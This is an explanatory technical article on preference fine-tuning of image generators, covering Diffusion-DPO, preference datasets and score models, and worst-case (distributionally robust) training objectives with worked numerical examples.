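# Distributionally robust optimisation in the preference fine-tuning of image generators

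## How image generators are tuned on preferences, and what a worst-case distribution is

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, which teaches it what pictures look like but little about which of two well-made pictures a person would prefer. It learns this in a second, much shorter stage called preference fine-tuning. People compare two images made from the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes the generator more likely to produce images like the marked ones.

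The usual method minimises the average loss over the marked pairs. This is the right target if the prompts and tastes in the data match those in actual use, but often they do not. Distributionally robust optimisation, a family of methods from operations research and statistics, instead considers the distributions close to the data and minimises the average loss under the worst one, where that loss is highest. Researchers have tried this on preference data mostly with language models, while experiments on image generators have mostly tested related methods.

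### Adding noise and predicting it

Most work on preference fine-tuning of image generators uses diffusion models. Training takes a clean image $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, picks a timestep $t$ between 1 and $T$, and blends the two. The standard blend, as Fu, Wang and colleagues set it out in *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025), is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

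The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards 0 as $t$ grows, so a low timestep gives a slightly grainy picture and a high one gives almost pure static. The network receives $x_t$, the timestep and the prompt $c$, and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$ of the noise. The denoising error is the squared difference between the noise added to the image and the noise the model predicts:

$$e_\theta = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \rVert^2 .$$

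Ordinary training lowers the average of this error across images, timesteps and draws of noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, typically over tens of steps.

Newer generators use the same principle but differ in the details. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, blends image and noise along a straight line, $(1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and trains the network to predict a velocity, $\epsilon - x_0$. The velocity error equals a denoising error multiplied by a weight that depends on the timestep, so formulas written for noise prediction carry over with small changes.

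The simplest way to push such a model towards good pictures is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further on chosen images with the ordinary denoising loss. This lowers the denoising error on good examples but makes no use of bad ones. A comparison between two images also identifies one that the model should move away from.

### From a choice between two images to a loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two images, a winner $x^w$ that someone preferred and a loser $x^l$ that they did not. To learn from such pairs, one needs a link between hidden quality and observed choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every image a hidden score, or reward, $r(c,x)$, and sets the probability of preferring the winner to

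$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

In this model, the probability that a person prefers one image to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each image has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that image has about a 73% chance, so people are still expected to choose the lower-scoring image some of the time.

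In an older, two-stage method, developers first fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then use reinforcement learning to raise the generator's expected reward. They add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before preference fine-tuning. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks: every update needs freshly generated samples, several large models must be held in memory, and training can exploit flaws in the reward model. Reinforcement learning is still widely used for image generators. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, a survey by Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), describes algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, which treat the denoising steps as a sequence of actions and reward the result.

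Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the same penalised goal: maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between the tuned model $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution,

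$$\pi^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c) .$$

Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, since it runs over every possible image. But it is the same for the winner and the loser, so it drops out of the difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the generator's own probabilities:

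$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which measures how much more strongly the model favours the winner over the loser than the reference model does. Training raises this margin. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference, which limits the gain in reward. Lai and colleagues explain that a small $\beta$ lets the model move far from the reference to increase reward, but reduces variety and risks instability.

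### From DPO to Diffusion-DPO

For a language model the probabilities in this loss are easy to compute, because the model outputs one for each word in turn. A diffusion model gives no such number for an image. Many different denoising paths can end in the same picture, and its probability is an integral over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T\mid c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T .$$

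With $T$ in the hundreds or thousands, this is infeasible during training. The problem is worse for other fast image generators. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) deals with models that produce an image in a handful of steps and often have no usable likelihood, so it estimates the probabilities from batches of samples instead.

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2023, gets around the integral in four moves.

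1. It gives a reward to a whole denoising path, and defines the reward of an image as the average over the paths that end in it. The DPO argument then goes through for paths, and $Z(c)$ cancels as before. The trouble is that the average over paths now sits inside $-\log\sigma$, where it is hard to estimate.
2. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Moving the average outside therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, and pushing down the bound limits the loss itself.
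3. Both models start from the same pure noise, so the log-ratio of two path probabilities is a sum of $T$ terms, one per denoising step. A sum of $T$ terms equals $T$ times the average term. A second use of Jensen's inequality moves that average outside too, and a single random timestep per pair is then enough for an unbiased estimate of the bound.
4. Each denoising step is a normal distribution, so its log-ratio comes down to a difference of squared errors. The true paths that lead to a given image are still impossible to sample cheaply, so training produces $x_t$ by adding noise to the image in the ordinary way.

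The second and third moves give genuine bounds, while the substitution in the fourth is an approximation. The result needs only denoising errors. Write $e^w_\theta$ and $e^l_\theta$ for the model's errors on the noised winner and loser, and $e^w_{\text{ref}}$ and $e^l_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference model at the same timestep and with the same noise. The loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \kappa\Big[\big(e^w_{\text{ref}} - e^w_\theta\big) - \big(e^l_{\text{ref}} - e^l_\theta\big)\Big],$$

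with the expectation over pairs, timesteps and noise. The scale factor $\kappa$ collects $\beta$, the number of steps and any constants, including the factor of one half that Fu and colleagues put on each error.

Suppose, for example, that at some timestep the model's error on the winner is 0.0002 lower than the reference model's, its error on the loser is 0.0001 higher, and the scale factor is 2,000. The margin is then $2{,}000 \times (0.0002 + 0.0001) = 0.6$. The logistic function gives $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.646$, so the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.646 \approx 0.44$. Before tuning, the model equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The magnitude of the loss's slope falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.35 at 0.6. Pairs with a small or negative margin therefore affect the model's updates more than pairs with a large one, though every pair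 has equal weight in the average loss.

The margin is also 0.6 if the error on the winner rises by 0.0001 and the error on the loser rises by 0.0004. The loss is the same as before, but the model has become worse at both images, so a low preference loss is weak evidence of good pictures. When Fu and colleagues tuned the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the errors on winners and losers both tended to rise while the gap between them widened as intended. Their remedy scales down the loser's part of the update whenever it would raise the winner's error. On the prompts of a standard benchmark, images from the model tuned this way beat those from plain Diffusion-DPO in 66% of comparisons by one automatic score and 79% by another.

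Diffusion-DPO, which minimises the average preference loss, works on large models. Esser and colleagues applied it to versions of their generator with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, training only small add-on matrices for 4,000 and 2,000 iterations respectively. They then asked people to compare images for 128 prompts, collecting about three votes per comparison. The voters preferred the tuned models both for following the prompt and for general quality. Plain preference optimisation of this kind is therefore a serious baseline for any worst-case method.

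### The preference data and the score models

Much of this research uses Pick-a-Pic as training data. To collect it, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which people wrote prompts, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and repeated the comparison until the user changed the prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a fine-tuned model called Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. The first release had over 500,000 examples, and Pick-a-Pic v2 has more than a million.

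Many of those examples share prompts. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reports about 59,000 unique prompts in v2, or about 17 entries per prompt. The repetition is also uneven. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) report that 34.9% of the examples in the earlier release used a prompt that occurred more than 50 times, and that these prompts made up 4.7% of the distinct ones. An average over such data therefore gives a small set of popular prompts about a third of the influence. Kirstain and colleagues corrected for this when they trained a model on their own data, weighting each example in inverse proportion to the frequency of its prompt.

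Preferences vary between users as well as between prompts. Pick-a-Pic records an anonymous identifier for each user, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses it to fit separate preferences for the 631 users with the most pairs. Plain preference optimisation ignores the identifier and fits one average preference, in which users with more pairs count for more.

For HPDv2, the other large collection, Wu and colleagues hired 50 labellers and 7 quality checkers, who made 798,090 choices over 433,760 images (the paper's abstract calls these pairs, but the counts in the paper add up to single images). In the training part, one person ranked each group of four images, which yields six pairs per group. The team took most of the prompts from a public log of user requests and had ChatGPT rewrite them, because the originals relied heavily on a few style words. About 15% contained the name of the illustrator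 Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contained the word "artstation". *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) judges HPDv2 the better source of clean labels of the two collections, though not free of bias.

Annotators often disagree even when preference data is collected carefully. Ten people judged each group in the HPDv2 test set. They agreed 93% of the time when the two images came from models of very different quality, such as Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the older GLIDE, but only 65% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0. Many preference pairs are close calls, and another person would have chosen the other image in some of them.

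Human comparisons are slow and costly, so most papers evaluate tuned generators with a score model, a network trained to predict human ratings of images. Three recur:

| Score model | Human judgements behind it |
|---|---|
| PickScore | Choices by users of the Pick-a-Pic application |
| HPSv2 | Choices by the contractors who labelled HPDv2 |
| ImageReward | Expert rankings on 8,878 prompts, giving 136,892 compared pairs |

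PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. Annotators for *ImageReward* (2023) rated images for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. Papers usually report a win rate, the share of prompts on which one generator's image scores higher than another's.

These scores are useful but far from exact. On held-out Pick-a-Pic choices, PickScore reached 70.5%, where random guessing earns 56.8% under a rule that gives half credit around ties. Kirstain et al. also asked friends and colleagues to guess the users' choices without knowing what the users had in mind, and these guessers reached 68.0%. When an image generator is tuned on Pick-a-Pic and then evaluated with PickScore, the training data and the evaluation metric come from the same population. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well the generator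 serves people with different tastes, whom worst-case training is meant to protect.

Supervised fine-tuning is a simple method, but it can also earn higher marks from score models than preference methods do. In Fu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward score was −0.05 for the original model, 0.17 after Diffusion-DPO and 0.66 after supervised fine-tuning. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.85, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 1.02. A plausible reason is that imitating example images improves a model when they are better than what it already produces, and makes it worse when they are not. Any comparison of preference methods therefore depends on the model they start from.

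### Training for the worst distribution near the data

A difference between the prompts or preferences in training and those met in use is a distribution shift. Plain preference optimisation makes no provision for one. Distributionally robust optimisation does: it seeks the model whose expected loss is lowest under the worst distribution in a set around the data. With $z$ for a preference pair and $\ell(\theta;z)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on it, the two problems are

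$$\text{plain:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \hat P}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst-case:}\quad \min_\theta\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

Here $\hat P$ is the distribution of the collected data, in which every pair has equal weight, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions from which the worst case comes. The $\sup$ is the largest expected loss over that set. The worst distribution $Q$ depends on $\theta$, so it changes as the model improves. Once training has lowered the loss on one kind of pair, another kind may have the highest loss.

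In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They place it between two older approaches. Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution and can fail badly if that distribution is wrong. Robust optimisation drops probabilities and prepares for the worst outcome, which is often too cautious to be practical. Distributionally robust optimisation still averages over outcomes but allows for uncertainty about their probabilities. Many modern ambiguity sets, the sets of distributions under consideration, contain every distribution within a chosen distance, the radius, of the observed data. At a radius of zero, the worst-case problem reduces to optimising for the observed data alone.

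Distributionally robust optimisation is usually abbreviated to DRO, but in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), DRO stands for Denoising Ranking Optimization. The paper's method, Diffusion-DRO, ranks expert images above the model's own samples by denoising error and does not use a worst-case distribution.

The min-max formula can change which model is selected. For example, a company might tune an image generator on preference pairs of which 90% concern fantasy portraits and 10% product photographs. Model A has an average loss of 0.50 on portraits and 0.80 on photographs, while model B has 0.56 and 0.60. On the training mix, A's average loss is $0.9\times0.50 + 0.1\times0.80 = 0.53$ and B's is 0.564, so plain preference optimisation selects A. Then a chain of online shops signs up, and half of all prompts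 ask for product photographs. The expected loss is now 0.65 for A and 0.58 for B. If the ambiguity set had contained every mix with up to half photographs, worst-case training would have selected B. The same reasoning applies to a change in tastes, with two groups of users in place of two kinds of prompt.

Model B performs worse when the mix stays the same, 0.564 against 0.53. Whether that is worth accepting depends on how likely the mix is to change and which mixes the ambiguity set includes. If the set had also included distributions that no customer would ever produce, the company would have given up performance to protect against those too.

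## Ways to define the worst case over preference data

The worst-case problem does not specify which distributions belong to the ambiguity set. That choice determines whether training prepares the model for different prompts, different users or wrong labels, and how hard the inner maximisation is to solve. Researchers often picture the maximisation as an adversary picking the distribution with the highest loss for the current model. The ambiguity set limits what the adversary may change.

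Researchers developed and tested the sets below on language models, where a preference pair is two written answers. The algebra uses only the loss on each pair, $\varphi(m) = -\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so it also applies to Diffusion-DPO.

### Reweighting the pairs: the Kullback-Leibler set

Take $n$ preference pairs with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ under the current model. Plain preference optimisation gives each pair the weight $1/n$. Now let the adversary choose other non-negative weights $p_1,\dots,p_n$, within a radius $\rho$ of equal weights:

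$$\max_{p}\ \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\log(n p_i)\le\rho,\qquad \sum_i p_i = 1 .$$

The sum in the first constraint is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new weights from equal ones. It is 0 when all weights are equal and $\log n$ when a single pair has all the weight. The KLDPO method in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) is based on this set.

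To solve the problem, attach a multiplier $\tau$ to the divergence constraint and a multiplier $\mu$ to the requirement that the weights sum to one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\ell_i + \tau\Big(\rho - \sum_i p_i\log(np_i)\Big) + \mu\Big(1-\sum_i p_i\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives $\ell_i - \tau(\log(np_i)+1) - \mu = 0$, and therefore

$$p_i = \frac1n\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\mu-\tau}{\tau}\right).$$

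Apart from $\ell_i$, everything on the right is the same for every pair, so the requirement that the weights sum to one settles it:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)} .$$

The worst-case weight on each pair is proportional to $\exp(\text{loss}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ acts as a temperature. A high temperature leaves the weights almost equal, and a low one concentrates them on the pairs with the highest losses.

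The value of the worst case follows from the same formula. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log(np_i) = \frac{\ell_i}{\tau} - \log\Big(\frac1n\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}\Big).$$

Multiply by $\tau p_i$, sum over the pairs and substitute the result into $\mathcal{L}$. The weighted losses cancel, and $\tau\rho$ plus a single logarithm remains. The right multiplier is the one that makes this expression smallest, so

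$$\max_p \sum_i p_i\ell_i = \min_{\tau\ge0}\left\{\tau\rho + \tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}\Big)\right\}.$$

The second term is the log-mean-exp loss. If a developer fixes the temperature in advance, the first term is constant and the developer only has to minimise the second.

For example, four pairs with losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.9 have a plain average loss of 0.80. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the losses are 1.22, 1.49, 2.01 and 6.69, which sum to 11.41, so the last pair receives 6.69/11.41, or about 0.59, of the weight. The weighted average loss is 1.31.

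| Temperature | Worst-case weights | Weighted loss | Divergence from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.11, 0.13, 0.18, 0.59 | 1.31 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.08, 0.85 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The two routes agree. At temperature 1 the log-mean-exp loss is 1.05, and adding the temperature times the radius of 0.26 gives 1.31 again.

The gradient of the log-mean-exp loss is $\sum_i p_i\nabla\ell_i$, an ordinary gradient with the worst-case weights in place of $1/n$. KLDPO therefore needs little more computation than plain preference optimisation. At each update, it computes the weights from the losses in the current batch and takes a weighted gradient step. Xu and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and batches of 128 to train Llama 3 models. When several processors share a batch, each holds only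 a few pairs, so Xu and colleagues collect the losses from all processors before computing the average used in the weights.

Reweighting within each batch limits the adversary to the examples in that batch. If 1% of the data concerns a rare kind of prompt, about 28% of batches of 128 and about 53% of batches of 64 contain no example of it, so reweighting those batches cannot help. The divergence also limits the adversary, because it is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to something outside the data. The adversary can make a rare kind of pair common but cannot introduce a new prompt, alter an answer or swap a winner and a loser. Dr. DPO, a related method for language models, also starts from a Kullback-Leibler set but is designed for noisy data.

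### Capping the weights: CVaR and total variation

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fixed fraction of outcomes, is also a worst case over reweighted data. The adversary may choose any weights that sum to one and give no pair more than $1/(\alpha n)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction. It maximises the weighted loss by giving the maximum weight to the pair with the highest loss, then to the next highest, until the total reaches one. When $\alpha n$ is a whole number, the result is the average loss over the worst $\alpha n$ pairs.

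An equivalent formula avoids sorting. For any threshold $\eta$, the weighted loss equals $\eta + \sum_i p_i(\ell_i-\eta)$. The cap limits how much each positive difference can contribute, and the negative ones can only lower the sum, which gives

$$\sum_i p_i\ell_i \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0).$$

Equality holds when $\eta$ separates the worst fraction from the rest and the weights are the adversary's best choice, so CVaR is the minimum of the right-hand side over $\eta$. A developer can learn $\eta$ and the model together by gradient descent. The formula is a special case of a duality result by Duchi and Namkoong, which Xu and colleagues use to derive the Kullback-Leibler loss.

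With the same four pairs and $\alpha = 0.5$, the cap is 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The result is $(0.7+1.9)/2 = 1.30$, nearly the same as the Kullback-Leibler value at temperature 1. The updates differ, though, because the two easy pairs have no effect on the model under CVaR but together get about a quarter of the weight under the Kullback-Leibler set. CVaR also weights the two hard pairs equally, even though one loss is almost three times the other. Its cap prevents any single pair from dominating, which exponential weights at a fixed temperature do not guarantee.

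A set based on total variation distance allows the adversary to move a share $\rho$ of the total weight from any pairs to any others. To maximise the loss, the adversary takes weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and puts all of it on the pair with the highest. At $\rho=0.2$ the four weights become 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.45, and the weighted loss is 1.14. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) mainly use this set in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, which addresses prompts in use that differ from those in fine-tuning. When training a reward model, they solve for the worst-case weights afresh in each batch. The worst case within a batch differs slightly from the worst case over the whole dataset, but they prove that, for reward models linear in fixed features, the gap shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\log b/b}$ for batches of size $b$.

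### Moving the pairs: the Wasserstein set

Reweighting the collected data cannot account for prompts of a kind missing from it. The Wasserstein distance allows for such prompts because it measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, where longer moves count for more. Within a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can replace a collected pair with a slightly different one that is not in the data. Xu and colleagues call their version WDPO.

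For the distance with squared costs, the inner problem has the dual form

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \min_{\eta\ge0}\left\{\eta\rho^2 + \frac1n\sum_i\sup_{z'}\big[\ell(z')-\eta\,d(z_i,z')^2\big]\right\},$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two pairs are. Around every collected pair $z_i$, the adversary looks for a nearby pair $z'$ with a much higher loss and pays a price $\eta$ per unit of squared distance. Solving this exactly would mean a separate search around each example at every update, with a neural network inside each search.

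For a small radius there is a shortcut. Let the adversary move pair $i$ by a small step $\delta_i$, with the average of $\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$ at most $\rho^2$. The loss then rises by about $\nabla_z\ell_i\cdot\delta_i$, where $\nabla_z\ell_i$ is the gradient with respect to the input, not the model's parameters. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average rise is largest when every step points along its gradient and is proportional to it in length. The worst-case loss becomes

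$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i + \rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\nabla_z\ell_i\rVert^2}.$$

Training against a Wasserstein ball is thus approximately plain preference optimisation plus a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input. Xu and colleagues take this result from work by Gao and others. If the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the approximation error is of order $1/n$ with high probability.

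A Wasserstein set ranks pairs differently from a reweighting set. Suppose two pairs both have a loss of 0.7, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt and answers has length 0.1 for one pair and 2 for the other. Kullback-Leibler reweighting gives both pairs the same weight. The Wasserstein adversary concentrates on the second pair and moves it 20 times as far, because a small change to its prompt or answers would raise the loss more.

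In practice, WDPO departs from the Wasserstein ball in two ways. Text consists of discrete tokens, which have no gradient, so the penalty acts on the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens. A nearby embedding may not correspond to any real sentence. Xu and colleagues also drop the square root, because averaging over the few examples on one processor made the penalty noisy. They justify this by the inequality $\sqrt x\le x$, which holds only for $x\ge1$. When the average squared gradient is below 1, the penalty without the root is no longer an upper bound on the original. The penalty also adds computation, because each update needs one gradient with respect to the input and another with respect to the parameters. For the model with 8 billion parameters, they ran only KLDPO.

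### Changing only the label

The sets so far cover prompts, answers and labels together. A narrower set fixes the prompt and both answers and lets the adversary change only which answer is labelled the winner. Jian and Yang (2026) derive the result in *TPO* for a label that may be flipped with probability up to $r$.

If the flip probability is $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is a mixture of the loss for the recorded label and the loss for the reverse:

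$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(m)+\varepsilon\,\varphi(-m) = \varphi(m)+\varepsilon\big[\varphi(-m)-\varphi(m)\big].$$

For the logistic loss the bracket is simple:

$$\varphi(-m)-\varphi(m) = \log\frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{-m}} = \log e^{m} = m .$$

The expected loss is therefore $\varphi(m)+\varepsilon m$. The adversary picks $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $r$ to make it as large as possible. With a positive margin the best choice is $\varepsilon=r$, and with a negative margin it is $\varepsilon=0$, since flipping the label would then help the model. The worst-case loss is

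$$\varphi(m)+r\max(m,0),$$

the ordinary loss plus $r$ times the positive part of the margin.

Plain preference optimisation always gains from a larger margin, however large it already is. The penalty ends that. For a positive margin the slope of the worst-case loss is $r-1/(1+e^m)$, which is zero at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

At $r=0.1$ the best margin is $\log 9\approx2.2$, and at $r=0.2$ it is $\log 4\approx1.4$. At these margins the model implicitly assigns a probability of exactly $1-r$ to the recorded winner being better. From $r=0.5$ upwards the best margin is 0, so the model would learn nothing from the pair.

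Label smoothing, an older technique, also mixes the two losses but fixes the flip probability at $r$ for every pair. Its loss is $\varphi(m)+rm$, without the restriction to positive margins. The losses at $r=0.1$ compare as follows:

| Margin | Plain | Label smoothing | Worst-case label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
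| 4 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The two methods are identical for pairs that the model already ranks as recorded, and they have the same best margin for $r$ below one half. When the model ranks a pair the other way, the worst-case loss corrects the model at full strength, while smoothing corrects it less strongly to account for possible label errors. At a margin of −1, the slopes are 0.73 for the worst-case loss and 0.63 for smoothing. A developer who believes that many of these pairs are mislabelled has reason to prefer smoothing.

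Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a softer kind of label. Their method, DPO-PRO, assumes that each pair comes with an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first answer, for example from several votes or from a reward model. The adversary may replace $q$ by any probability $p$ within a chi-squared distance of $\rho$:

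$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho .$$

The expected loss is linear in $p$, so the worst case lies at one end of the interval. With $m$ as the margin of the first answer over the second,

$$\hat p = \begin{cases}\max\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } m>0,\\ \min\{1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } m\le0.\end{cases}$$

The adversary always shifts the probability away from the answer that the model favours. The difference between the two logistic losses is the margin $m$, so DPO-PRO adds a penalty of $|m|$ times the size of the shift. Computing this penalty takes a few arithmetic operations per pair.

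The shift is largest when people are closely divided. With $\rho=0.1$, if 95% of people prefer the first answer, the worst case is 88% and the best margin falls from 2.9 to 2.0. If 70% prefer it, the worst case is 56% and the best margin falls from 0.85 to 0.22. When the majority is below about 65%, the best margin is zero because the interval includes an even split. Kim and colleagues describe the effect as a penalty on confidence where the preference signal is weak.

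If only one person has judged a pair, as in ordinary preference data, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the formula gives an interval of zero width and DPO-PRO is the same as plain preference optimisation. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with $1-\epsilon$ and 0 with $\epsilon$, which restores the penalty but makes it equally strong for every pair. The training part of HPDv2, an image collection, has one ranking per group of images, so DPO-PRO would need either this fix or a score model to supply $q$. Jian and Yang's flip set avoids this problem because it measures distance by the probability of a flip and can start from a label recorded as certain.

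Kim and colleagues give two reasons for using the narrow set. First, developers control the prompts and answers and can collect more of them, whereas human disagreement persists however large the dataset becomes. Second, an adversary that can change everything can put weight on prompts that hardly anyone would write, which slows the model's improvement on the prompts that matter. The first reason is weaker for public image data. Prompts in Pick-a-Pic are heavily repeated, and collecting more examples from the same web application would not make them resemble the requests of, say, an advertising agency.

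Label sets also give each pair its own radius, so the adversary can push all the labels towards the worst case at once. With a Kullback-Leibler or CVaR set, the adversary can add weight to one pair only by taking it from others.

### Mixtures of groups

If the developer knows which groups the data comes from, the adversary can choose among mixtures of those groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, divide the pairs into $K$ groups, such as people from different countries or prompts on different subjects. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average preference loss in group $g$, they solve

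$$\min_\theta\max_{\omega}\ \sum_{g=1}^{K}\omega_g L_g(\theta),\qquad \omega_g\ge0,\quad\sum_g\omega_g=1 .$$

The sum is linear in the group weights $\omega$, so it is maximised by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, and the objective equals that loss. The set contains every possible mixture of groups, so it has no radius. The adversary can change how common each group is but not the weighting of pairs within a group, so a group's average loss still counts each of its pairs equally.

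Of the two models for portraits and product photographs, the group objective would select model B, whose highest group loss is 0.60, over model A, whose highest is 0.80, even if product photographs made up one prompt in a thousand. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective can be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they also study a compromise between the worst group and the average.

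Putting all the weight on the worst group at every update would make training unstable, so the algorithm changes the weights gradually. At each update, it draws a pair from one group, multiplies that group's weight by an exponential of the loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then takes a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's new weight. Both the weight update and the gradient step correct for group size, because larger groups are drawn more often.

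Over many updates, the weights become proportional to the exponential of each group's accumulated loss times the step size. Suppose two groups start with equal weight, their losses stay at 0.5 and 0.8, and the step size is 0.1. After one round the weights are 0.49 and 0.51. After 100 rounds the accumulated difference is 30, the ratio of the weights is $e^{3}\approx20$, and the second group has 95% of the weight. If its loss falls below that of the first group, weight starts to shift back to the first group. The formula resembles the one for KLDPO, but it weights groups instead of pairs and uses accumulated losses instead of current ones. One odd pair therefore has little influence on the weights unless its whole group does badly.

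Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to the prompt, which lets the model respond to each group differently. An image service could do the same only if it knew the user's group. Their abbreviation, GRPO, causes confusion because it also stands for a reinforcement-learning algorithm that is common in image generation but does not use a worst-case group.

### Nesting groups, prompts and labels

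A group mixture cannot represent a change in the prompts that one group writes, nor wrong labels within it. Jian and Yang combine the three kinds of uncertainty for language models in a method called TPO, with a separate radius for each. They leave the two answers in each pair as collected. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega}\ \sum_g \omega_g\ \max_{Q_g}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}\big[\varphi(m)+r_g\max(m,0)\big].$$

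The innermost part of the worst case is the label-flip loss, where labels in group $g$ flip with probability up to $r_g$. At the next level, $Q_g$ ranges over a Wasserstein ball of prompt distributions for that group. At the outermost level, the group shares $\omega$ may differ from those in the training data by at most a fixed total variation distance. If the prompt and label radii are zero, the method becomes a group method with limited mixtures.

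The nesting works because the adversary can solve the layers from the inside out. The worst label for each prompt and pair of answers has a closed form. The adversary uses the resulting losses to find the worst prompts in each group, then uses the groups' losses to find the worst group shares. Jian and Yang call such a set rectangular, meaning that a choice at one level does not use up the allowance at another.

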